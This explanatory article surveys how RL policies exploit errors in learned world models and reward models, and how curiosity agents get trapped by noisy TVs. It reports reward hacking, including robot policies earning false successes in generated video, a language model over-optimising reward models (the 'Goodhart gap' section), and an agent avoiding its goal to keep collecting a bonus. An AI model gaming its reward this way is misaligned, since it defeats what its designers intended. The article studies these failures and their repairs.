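Low-quality records leave more room for improvement, so an agent gains more by trying something new, as with the slot machines. Narrow records may contain too little information for the models to represent the real possibilities, which would make averaging over the models less useful.

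Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct comparison because nothing else changes. The penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the Hopper medium dataset and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-turning task with human demonstrations, but the two gains needed different penalty weights. Across the D4RL walking tasks, weights of 0.04 and 0.2 barely changed the average score, while a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. In the mazes where NEUBAY had some success, every penalty tested lowered the average sharply. A penalty therefore won't necessarily help, even when the data are narrow.

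Memory mattered less than one would expect from the slot machines. A version of NEUBAY that saw only the current state averaged 75.8 on the D4RL walking tasks, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and it scored slightly higher than the full version on another set of walking tasks. In the mazes, the version without memory almost always failed. For the walking robots, most of NEUBAY's success probably comes from its long rollouts and stable models rather than from learning which world it is in.

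Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. The methods they compared against, including MOPO, were also tuned this way. Without such tests, an engineer would also have to decide in advance whether to use a penalty, which Ni and colleagues suggest adding where safety is critical.

### Seeking out what the model doesn't know

The argument for caution is weaker in online training, where a mistake produces data that can correct it. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. The agent follows the best policy in this model and updates the model with what it observes. In the maze, it would treat an unexplored room as if it contained an exit and go to look. If it found no exit, it would correct the model. R-MAX is almost the reverse of MOReL, which sends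 the agent from unknown territory to a state with a very low reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX can reach a near-optimal average reward in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Modern versions limit their optimism to outcomes that are plausible given the data. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) compares several ways to use an uncertain model. The table shows simplified versions of them, along with a penalty, applied to the five-model example.

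| Rule | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one standard deviation | 4.9 | 2.8 | Familiar |
| Use the average (greedy) | 5.0 | 6.0 | Unfamiliar |
| Use one model drawn at random (Thompson sampling) | About 5 | 2, 5, 8, 11 or 4 | Depends on the draw |
| Add one standard deviation (optimism) | 5.1 | 9.2 | Unfamiliar |

The greedy rule explores here only because the unfamiliar action's average is higher. If its average were 4.5, the agent might never try it, even though one model predicts a return well above 5. Thompson sampling would sometimes draw that model and try the action.

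Bayrooti and colleagues' method, HOT-GP, combines Thompson sampling with optimism. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state and the reward together, including how they are related, because the best plausible next state and the best plausible reward may be incompatible. For example, if fast steps earn a robot less reward because they use more energy, an agent that treated speed and reward as independent could predict a step that was both very fast and very well rewarded. HOT-GP looks for transitions that are plausible as a whole and could yield a high reward. In simulated control tasks, it learned at least as efficiently as existing methods on standard benchmarks and much faster where rewards were rare, actions were penalized or some regions were hard to explore.

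A policy with this kind of optimism visits a room the model is uncertain about only if a good return there is plausible, whereas a curiosity policy may visit it for the prediction error alone.

### Offline first, then online

Many practical systems would train on old records and then continue to learn in use. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether optimism or pessimism in offline training prepares a policy better for this. It compares four policies trained offline, ranging from the most optimistic, which maximises predicted return, to the most pessimistic, which minimises model uncertainty. After further training online, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task was unchanged, but the most optimistic did best when the task's dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings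 with different tasks and data.

The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies offline and chooses among them later. It tries them briefly on the new task, keeps the most promising, and learns online which to use in each state. At each step, it further trains only the policy in use.

On 12 D4RL datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 when the task stayed the same and 77.3 when gravity, friction, noise and rewards changed. MBPO, which started from scratch with the same number of online steps, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. Three methods without a world model averaged between 40 and 45 on the changed tasks, below MBPO even though they had trained offline first. All these methods differ from HiP3 in too many ways for the comparisons to isolate the effect of optimism. A version of HiP3 that kept only one policy is a better comparison, and it had a lower average score on all 12 changed tasks.

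HiP3's initial trials take place in the real environment, although the agent doesn't train on them. In a test on four datasets, ranking the policies from offline data instead of these trials lowered the average score from 82.1 to 78.4. HiP3 also tends to get worse at the start of online training before it improves, which could matter on a physical robot.

### Can caution make exploitation worse?

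Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious offline training can increase later exploitation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of answers in which people or other models had preferred one answer to the other. A setting called β controlled how strongly the training held the model to its original behaviour. They then trained the model further to score highly with three smaller networks that had learned to predict preferences, and checked its real performance on school mathematics problems.

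The exploited network here is a reward model, which scores answers, not a world model. There are no imagined rollouts, so the result is at most an analogy for the methods above.

Sahoo and colleagues divide predicted reward and real accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They call the difference the Goodhart gap, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The gap, summed over training with negative values counted as zero, totaled 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

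This evidence is weak because the paper reports only one total for each value of β, without error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The value of β also set the strength of a penalty during the later online training, so the runs differed in their online training as well as in their offline caution.

The measure may also be at fault. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by definition means that real accuracy had risen more, relative to its start, than the predicted reward. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce this, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about 0.0000001, included to avoid division by zero. Any correct answers would make the gap hugely negative, and the total would count it as zero. If this happened, the run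 with the lowest β would have a small total whether or not it exploited the reward model.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of answers, which makes the reward model easier to exploit. But the measured randomness of the answers was nearly the same at all three values of β, and rose slightly during online training in the most cautious run. In their appendix, they also derive the opposite relationship, in which randomness increases with β. The three reward networks did disagree more at higher β, with average standard deviations of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, but this alone doesn't show that caution caused the exploitation. A fairer test would keep the online penalty the same in every run and repeat each run several times.

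## Can a world model be repaired where the policy exploits it?

An agent that can still act in the real environment can correct its world model's errors, whereas penalties and cautious value estimates leave the errors in place and are meant to stop the policy from exploiting them. The policy helps to find the errors because training has already steered it towards ones that inflate its return.

### The repair loop

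The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy in the world model.
2. Run the policy in the real environment and record every transition.
3. Add the new transitions to the old ones and retrain the world model.
4. Return to step 1.

In the maze, the policy sends the robot to the imaginary gap, where it bumps into the wall. The recorded data now includes a move into the wall that left the robot where it was. After retraining, the model no longer predicts a gap there, so the policy no longer favors that route. Adding data from the learner's own runs is called data aggregation. *RENEW* cites DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert supplies corrections wherever a learned model fails. A world model doesn't need an expert, because the environment supplies the correct next state.

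Online exploitation is therefore partly self-correcting, but the correction can be slow. In the earlier example of a hundred worthless plans, the robot carries out the plan with the highest estimate in each round, and the model learns that plan's true return. The highest estimate is about 2.5 at first and still about 1.2 after ten rounds. Correcting all the overestimates takes about 50 rounds. A neural network should need fewer, since learning that one stretch of wall is solid usually improves its predictions for similar stretches.

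The loop corrects underestimates less well than overestimates, as Aminmansour and colleagues pointed out, and some exploitable error will nearly always remain. Each correction also requires a real failure, which may be minor in a maze but could be a collision on a road.

Offline training rules out collecting new data from the environment, and rollouts imagined by the world model can't replace that data. Any repair has to use information from outside both the recorded dataset and the model.

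### Collecting data at the edge of what the model knows

The loop can also stall if the policy collects the wrong data. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Peng and colleagues, describes a vicious cycle in which a bad model leads the policy to collect uninformative data, so the model stays bad. Data from familiar corridors teach the model little, and an imagined route far beyond what it has learned may not correspond to any place the robot can go. The most useful data come from the knowledge boundary, where the model's predictions start to become unreliable.

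The method adds five small networks to Dreamer, each of which predicts the next observation in compressed form. The policy receives a bonus when the networks disagree, which draws the agent towards the boundary. Their disagreement is also used to decide which imagined rollouts to discard. The program flags a state if disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the usual level for that step of a rollout, and it discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Disagreement normally grows with every imagined step, so a single threshold for all steps would penalise ordinary exploration, and it did worse in a test.

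In a simulated motorway drive, the method earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for Dreamer. The bonus and the filter each beat Dreamer when used separately, and combining them did best. Measured crash intensity also rose by about a quarter, roughly in line with the increase in distance driven.

### How a video model creates a false success

The main current example of the problem is robot policies trained inside generated video. These policies are usually vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output robot arm movements. Engineers first train them to imitate demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could improve them further, but on a physical robot someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and mistakes can break things.

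A video world model replaces the robot and its surroundings with video. It generates the next camera frames from recent ones and the policy's next few movements. A reward model, usually a separate network, then predicts from the frames of each imagined rollout whether the task succeeded.

Most robot datasets consist mainly of successful runs because they are made for imitation, as Liu, Bai and colleagues point out in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026). A video model trained on them has seldom seen a gripper close and miss. If the gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a cup, the model may show the cup rising, even though a real gripper would come up empty. The reward model correctly recognises a lifted cup in the video and gives a reward of 1. Training on this false reward makes the inaccurate grasp more probable.

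Liu and colleagues tested how much near-misses matter by removing them from the video model's training data. On three tasks, the generated video showed the correct outcome, success or failure, in 54% to 66% of test clips without near-misses in the training data, compared with 90% to 92% with them.

False successes also weaken the signal from real ones. A common training algorithm, GRPO, runs the policy several times from the same start and reinforces the rollouts that score above the group's average. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and each success is 0.75 above it. If two of the six failures are wrongly scored as successes, the average rises to 0.5 and all four are 0.5 above it, so GRPO reinforces the real successes less than before and the false ones just as much as the real ones.

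### WoVR

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace false successes to errors that build up over a long rollout and to a policy that moves away from the training data.

WoVR uses a video generator with about 5 billion parameters. To keep the scene from drifting, the generator always receives the first frame of the run along with the most recent ones. The method then changes where imagined rollouts start. Some begin from recorded frames just before the moment when the original policy usually fails, such as a grasp. If the grasp comes at frame 96 and the model generates eight frames at a time, a rollout from the beginning needs twelve stretches of generated video to get there. A rollout that starts at frame 96 begins with real images of the gripper approaching the object. (MBPO starts its short rollouts from recorded states for much the same reason.)

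WoVR also runs the repair loop once. It trains the video model on 1,500 runs by the original policy, then trains the policy inside that model. Next, it collects 1,000 runs by the changed policy, refines the video model with them, and continues training the policy in the refined model.

The main tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, so a conventional physics simulator stands in for the real world. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites of ten, and every method could use 2,500 runs per suite. *WMPO* (2025), an earlier method, also trains the policy entirely inside generated video. In this comparison, it trained its video model once and did not refine it. The table gives percentage success rates for policies that started from one demonstration per task.

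| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO directly in LIBERO | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Training directly in LIBERO gained only about 4 points, because 2,500 runs are too few for GRPO. A video model trained on the same number of runs can generate as many practice runs as the policy needs. WMPO gained nothing on the Long suite, where tasks take the most steps and errors have the most time to grow. When the policy started from the full set of demonstrations, it had less room to improve, and the average rose from 88.1% to 92.4% with WMPO and 96.0% with WoVR.

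### How much did the repair contribute?

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of WoVR and retested it on the Spatial and Object suites.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0 |
| No refinement, 1,500 runs by the original policy | 75.8 |
| No refinement, 2,500 runs by the original policy | 77.5 |
| Refinement, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 82.5 |

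The fairest test of the repair compares two versions that both used 2,500 runs. The version with all its runs from the original policy reached 77.5%, only 1.7 points more than with the first 1,500 runs alone. Taking the last 1,000 runs from the changed policy instead raised the result by 5 points, to 82.5%, so which policy collects the data matters as well as how much there is. Starting rollouts near critical moments added 2.8 points.

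Most of the improvement came before any repair. WMPO averaged 66.6% on these two suites, so WoVR was already about 11 points ahead of it without refinement. The better video model probably accounts for much of that lead, since the choice of starting frames seems to add only about 3 points. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only how the video model's design features affect video quality, not how they affect the policy. The scores also have no error bars, and the test leaves out the Long suite, where repair might matter most.

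The training curves show the exploitation more directly. Before the refinement, the success rate in generated video could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind, but the gap narrowed afterward.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on two physical robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, average success was 51.1% for the original policy, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, the figures were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. The gains varied a lot by task. Success at picking up a banana rose from 36.7% to 86.7%, but WoVR beat WMPO at opening a drawer by only one trial out of 30. On the Piper arm, WoVR succeeded in 26 of 90 trials and WMPO in 17, a difference that could be partly chance. These trials compare whole methods, so they don't show how much the refinement helped on physical robots.

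### An exploit and its repair

In the World-VLA-Loop experiments, one exploit disappeared after the video model was repaired. The task was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in generated video, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the video model mispredicted the results of such movements. Liu and colleagues ran this policy on the real robot, added its successes and near-misses to the data, and retrained the video model. They then trained a new policy from the original starting point, and its movements were more precise.

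| Task | Original policy | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the second round added four successes on each task, too few to rule out chance. The second video model also had more training data than the first, and this experiment, unlike WoVR's, had no comparison with an equal amount of extra data from the old policy.

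World-VLA-Loop also trains its video model to predict success or failure from its own internal signals. The prediction provides the reward, and training the model to make it also improves the video. Without the success prediction, the share of clips with the correct outcome fell from at least 90% to between 68% and 80% on the same three tasks. A general-purpose vision-language model that judged success from the same generated frames was less accurate and matched the true outcome in 58% of clips on one task.

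*VLAW* (2026) uses the same real runs to repair both the world model and the reward model, since either can produce a false success. It also mixes these new runs with the world model's original training data so that the model keeps its broad coverage. The policy then learns from imagined rollouts that the updated reward model classifies as successful.

### Reducing the reward instead

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model as it is and reduce the reward for unreliable video, an approach closer to MOPO's penalty than to a repair. A separate network gives each eight-frame stretch of video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To train this network, they generated video from recorded movements and compared it with what the camera had really filmed. During policy training, the reward R becomes

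(1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the reduction. With α = 0.3, a success with a hallucination score of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. Even the worst possible score leaves a reward of 0.7, while a failure in accurate video earns 0.

Reducing the reward for a hallucinated success helps only if its group contains other successes. HaWMPO's version of GRPO divides the difference between each rollout's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the hallucinated success is the only success in its group, reducing its reward shrinks both numbers by the same factor, and training reinforces it as strongly as before. If the group also contains a success in reliable video, training reinforces the reliable one more strongly.

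The scores seem fairly accurate. People labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated, and a randomly chosen hallucinated clip scored higher than a randomly chosen one without hallucinations about 94% of the time. For a standard measure of image quality, the figure was only 31%, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture doesn't show that the physics is right. But the scoring network learned from recorded movements, and a policy trained against it could find hallucinations that the network misses.

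On three LIBERO suites, HaWMPO had an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without refinement. It scored 8 points higher on Spatial and 2.6 higher on Object, but 2.4 lower on Goal. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 lifted its Goal score from 61.6% to 66.2%, above the WoVR version's 64.0%. Like λ in MOPO, α has no single value that works best everywhere, and good values were found only by testing the trained policies. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27.

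These results can't be compared directly with WoVR's own, because Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR without refinement scored 49.6% on Object, whereas Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2% for theirs. Chen and colleagues left out the refinement because they expect it to help their method as much as it helps WoVR. They didn't test this, and a repaired video model might produce fewer hallucinations for the score to detect.

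### Asking which transition looks more realistic

RENEW is designed for offline training and uses a person's knowledge of the physical world instead of new trials. Almost anyone can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even though few people could demonstrate how to drive one out of a near-collision. RENEW therefore has a judge compare two imagined transitions and choose the more realistic one.

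The wording of the question matters. A judge asked which of two maze runs is better might well choose the one that reaches the exit sooner by going through a wall, and that answer would reinforce the exploitation.

To learn from the answers, RENEW uses the probability that the world model itself gives to each transition. Let p be the model's probability for transition A and q its probability for transition B. The method takes the chance that a judge prefers A to be

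p/(p + q),

and training adjusts the model to make the judge's actual answers more probable. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to staying put. It then implies only a 10% chance that a judge would find staying put more realistic. When the judge chooses staying put, training raises that transition's probability relative to the other, and the gap starts to close. For longer stretches, p and q are the products of the probabilities of their steps.

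Each answer provides little information because it identifies only the more plausible of two outcomes, while a recorded transition gives the whole next state. A world model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match or beat the same network trained on a thousand real transitions. RENEW is therefore more practical for repairing a model that is already mostly right than for training a new one. It uses an ensemble of three models and asks more questions about states where they disagree.

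The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes. Each model had trained on 500 recorded transitions, and both repair methods used 1,600 answers.

| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

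In the 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW removed about three quarters of the errors. Its advantage over random questions was smaller in the larger mazes, where the same number of answers had to cover more squares. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while 100,000 answers about random states made it worse, apparently because training overwrote correct predictions. But on two simple control tasks with continuous states, where disagreement was a less reliable guide to errors, random questions worked better, at least when each question compared two outcomes.

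A program, not a person, answered all of these questions, picking the more realistic transition by comparing both with the true next state. Anyone with such a program could train the model directly on the true next states, and the paper concedes that its method is then a diluted form of ordinary supervised learning. Human judges would make mistakes and might miss subtle errors, such as slightly wrong friction.

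The experiments also never trained a policy in a repaired model. They measured prediction error, accuracy and ensemble disagreement, so they don't show whether a policy would exploit the repaired model less or earn a higher real return. An accuracy of 97.2% could still leave about 11 wrong transitions in a 10 × 10 maze, if all 100 squares and four moves count, and a policy may need only one imaginary gap near the exit to exploit the model. If all three models predict the same gap, RENEW will generate few queries about it.

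## Why do curiosity agents get stuck on unpredictable noise?

Repairing a world model takes data from the places where it is wrong. A curiosity agent looks for such places from the start, because its intrinsic reward is the predictor's error. As long as training reduces the error, the agent keeps moving on to unfamiliar places, but it can get stuck where the error doesn't fall.

### Schmidhuber's two designs

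Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the first agent of this kind in 1990 and published it in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The agent had two networks, as Schmidhuber (2019) recounts in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*. A world model learned to predict the effects of actions, and a controller, which would now be called a policy, learned to choose actions that made the model's errors large. The model had an extra output that predicted the size of its own error. The program could calculate how a small change in the action would change this predicted error, then adjust the controller to increase it.

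Schmidhuber expected the agent to become bored with each situation as the model learned to predict it, but this happens only if the model can improve. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) points out that in a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on the random parts because the model keeps making errors there. Schmidhuber's second design therefore rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead of prediction error, an idea now known as learning progress. He tested it in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The comparison didn't include the 1990 design, so it doesn't show how badly the random reactions would have distracted an agent rewarded for error.

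Schmidhuber conceded in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005) that the 1990 design was based on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

### Leaves in a breeze

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues went back to using prediction error as the reward because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They changed what the predictor has to predict instead of what the agent is rewarded for.

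"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Predicting the position of every leaf is practically impossible, so a pixel predictor keeps making large errors. The agent is rewarded for those errors, so it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. Good features would represent the agent's own movements and things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but would ignore the leaves.

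The module learns such features by training three networks together, where s is the current image, a the action and s′ the next image:

- **Encoder:** turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s).
- **Inverse model:** guesses the action from the features before and after it, â = g(φ(s), φ(s′)).
- **Forward model:** predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, φ̂(s′) = f(φ(s), a).

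The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error, with a constant η to set its scale:

r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Training the module minimises (1 − β)L_I + βL_F, where L_I is the inverse model's error in predicting the action and L_F is half the forward model's squared error. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, which gives most of the weight to L_I. If training minimised only L_F, the encoder could turn every image into the same 288 numbers, making prediction perfect and the reward always zero. Including L_I prevents this, because identical features would contain no information about the action. Minimising L_I also doesn't require the encoder to represent the leaves, because they move in the same way whatever the agent does.

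In one test, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and had it find an object at least 270 steps away in the nine-room maze. The agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels struggled, although it had learned the same task without the noise. With the object 350 steps away and no noise, the full method succeeded in 66% of its runs (presumably two of three), and the pixel version failed in all three. When random numbers replaced the curiosity reward, no agent reached the object, so the reward must carry some information about what is new.

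Curiosity can also fade too soon. An agent trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. After further curiosity training there, it covered only 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it. With almost no reward left, its policy deteriorated.

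### A new room and a random screen

Suppose an agent can visit a new room or watch a screen that shows a random digit from 0 to 9 at every step. The predictor's squared error in the room is 20 on the first visit and halves with each visit. On the screen, all ten digits are equally likely, so the best guess is their average, 4.5. The average squared error is then

2 × (4.5² + 3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²)/10 = 8.25,

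and it stays there for ever.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the room | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Average reward at the screen | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

By the third visit, the room gives a reward of only 5, and the agent gets more at the screen. The total reward from the room can never exceed 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40, however often the agent returns, while the screen gives that much in five steps.

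Finding another unexplored room hardly changes this. If each visit takes one step, the agent gets 13.5 more reward from its first two visits to a new room than it would from the screen in the same time. But a step through a familiar corridor gives no reward, so the agent misses the 8.25 it would have received from the screen. Ignoring discounting, a trip with two such steps, one each way, loses 16.5, which is more than the room can add. The agent would leave the screen only if unexplored rooms were almost next door to one another.

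A task reward may not draw the agent away either. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at an exit 350 steps away is worth only about 0.03 to an agent at the screen. Even if an engineer multiplies the curiosity reward by 0.01, the screen yields 0.0825 per step, so watching it forever is worth 8.25. A much smaller weight would make the exit more attractive than the screen, but it would shrink the reward for exploring rooms by the same factor.

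### What agents learn from curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. For most of the study, curiosity was the only reward. Training used neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. Even the end signal can help an agent learn to score well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

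The agents nevertheless earned more points than a random player in roughly 70% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, which keeps prediction difficult. Losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks, which the predictor already predicts accurately, so the agent learns to stay alive. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. In a two-player version of Pong, one agent controlled both paddles and produced rallies so long that they broke the game software.

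The study also compared ways of encoding the image. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The 2017 inverse-model features beat features from a network with random, untrained weights in only 55% of the Atari games, although the learned features seemed to transfer better to new Mario levels. Burda and colleagues also note that inverse-model features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, the features could omit the other driver's car as well as the leaves.

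Success at these games doesn't show that prediction error is a good reward in general. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so curiosity and score tend to rise together. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. OpenAI, where two of the study's lead researchers worked, reported that even in Pong against the computer, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it.

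OpenAI also reports that a curious agent learned to bowl better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. Its researchers think the agent bowled strikes to see the scoreboard flash afterward, because the flashing is hard to predict. If the scoreboard had flashed after misses instead, the agent might have learned to miss.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues built a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms to produce the noisy-TV problem, which had not appeared in the games. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time.

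Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They compared agents with and without the television, using both inverse-model features and random features. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", but that agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if the runs were long enough. They plot the rewards over training but don't quantify the delay.

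The result confirms that the trap is real, since curious agents could solve the same maze without the television and its control. But the study generally averaged three runs per setting, which is too few to estimate how often an agent escapes. Burda and colleagues don't explain the successful runs. Perhaps those agents occasionally reached the goal through random actions, and the task reward then reinforced the route.

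Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a similar effect in simple grid worlds with four or six rooms. Without a television, an agent rewarded for squared error explored more than one with no intrinsic reward, but it failed to explore much of the environment when its actions could set off a noisy television.

### Why an error may never go away

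Mavor-Parker and colleagues divide the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Prediction error combines noise, variance and bias. Noise is the spread of real outcomes around their average. Variance is the part of the error that comes from training on one particular dataset rather than another, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Bias is the difference between the true average outcome and the average prediction over many possible training sets, and it can remain however much data the predictor gets. A curiosity agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error.

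The environment itself can be random, as with the digit screen, which shows pure noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a similar test with images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always the same 0, while after a 1 it was a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor learned to predict the repeated 0, but its error on the random digits stayed much higher, so a curiosity agent would get more reward by watching them.

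Features from an inverse model can filter out static that fills part of the view regardless of the agent's actions, but they can fail when the agent triggers the randomness. Suppose the agent has a remote control that switches a TV to a random picture. To infer that the agent pressed the button, the inverse model must detect that the picture changed, so training encourages the encoder to represent what is on the screen. The forward model still can't predict the next picture, so its error persists.

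Randomness in the agent's own controls can have the same effect. OpenAI describes experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the controller sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the current one. Researchers use these "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, but they also make it unpredictable whether a step at a doorway takes the agent into the next room. If the agent gets through with probability p, and D is the squared distance between the features of the two possible next images, the lasting error is p(1 − p)D. At p = 0.75, that is about 0.19D. D can be large because two rooms can look very different, so the agent may keep earning curiosity reward by going back and forth through a familiar doorway.

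**The predictor may be too limited.** Suppose a lamp's brightness is 0, 9 and 0 at three equally common positions in a corridor, and the predictor can fit only a straight line. Its best line is flat, at a brightness of 3, so the average squared error is (9 + 36 + 9)/3 = 18. That is more than twice the error from the random digits, even though the lamp is not random. A network able to fit a curve would remove the error.

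Some events are unpredictable only because the predictor lacks information. If a light switches between 0 and 10 at every step, a predictor with the last value as input can forecast the next one exactly. If its input covers only the rest of the room, its best guess is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 every time. Similarly, the door on a hidden timer would be predictable if the predictor had a clock.

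Burda and colleagues warn that the last two causes can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness, but they need different remedies. A larger network or an extra sensor would stop the lamp or the light from attracting the agent, but neither would make the random digits predictable. An engineer can't tell from the error alone which remedy to try.

### A bonus for worthless information

An agent that keeps watching the television may be maximising its reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat this as reward hacking, which they define as settling on behaviour that maximises the combined task and bonus rewards at the expense of the task reward. The designer adds the bonus because new information should help the agent earn more later, but the agent receives the bonus whether or not the information helps.

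To make this precise, they treat learning itself as a decision problem. The agent's situation includes its physical state s and its history h, which is everything it has observed so far. Let V*(s, h) be the highest expected return from that situation, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The value of the information in h is

V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The formula holds the physical state fixed, so the difference comes only from what the agent has learned.

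Suppose the maze has four closed rooms, one of which contains the exit, and each takes ten steps to check. On average, the agent checks 2.5 rooms, which takes 25 steps. If it learns that one room is empty, three remain, and the average falls to 20 steps. At a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, that knowledge is worth 5, although the empty room gave no reward. Seeing a thousand random digits leaves the average at 25 steps, so it is worth nothing, even though the total prediction error is about 8,250.

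The same digits could be valuable in another task. If the screen displayed the code to a lock on the exit, the agent would benefit greatly from seeing it once but gain nothing from seeing it again. Prediction error doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how well the predictor forecasts the screen, not what the agent could do with the digits.

Lidayan and colleagues demonstrate reward hacking with two other bonuses. In one experiment, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus for variety in its last ten pulls led it to alternate between that lever and useless ones. Its total reward, including the bonus, was higher than if it had always pulled the rewarding lever, but its real reward was lower. In the other experiment, an underpowered car had to build up speed in a valley before it could climb to a goal. A bonus for distance from the bottom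 of the valley helped the car get higher early in training. Later, the policy avoided the goal because reaching it would have ended the run and stopped the bonus.

Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions instead of surprise doesn't solve the problem. Lidayan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such an agent may sit in front of a blank wall, where prediction is easy and there is nothing to learn.

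Calling television-watching a hack assumes that the agent has a real task to neglect. Most of Burda and colleagues' agents trained on curiosity alone, and an agent that maximises its only reward sacrifices nothing by that definition. The value of what it learns then depends on the tasks someone may give it later. The definition also fits some causes of lasting error better than others. Knowing when a door on a hidden timer will open could save the robot many steps, so that information would be valuable. But a predictor without a clock can't learn the timing, and the robot may stand at the door collecting rewards for errors that teach it nothing.

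## Which curiosity rewards resist noise, and what do they cost?

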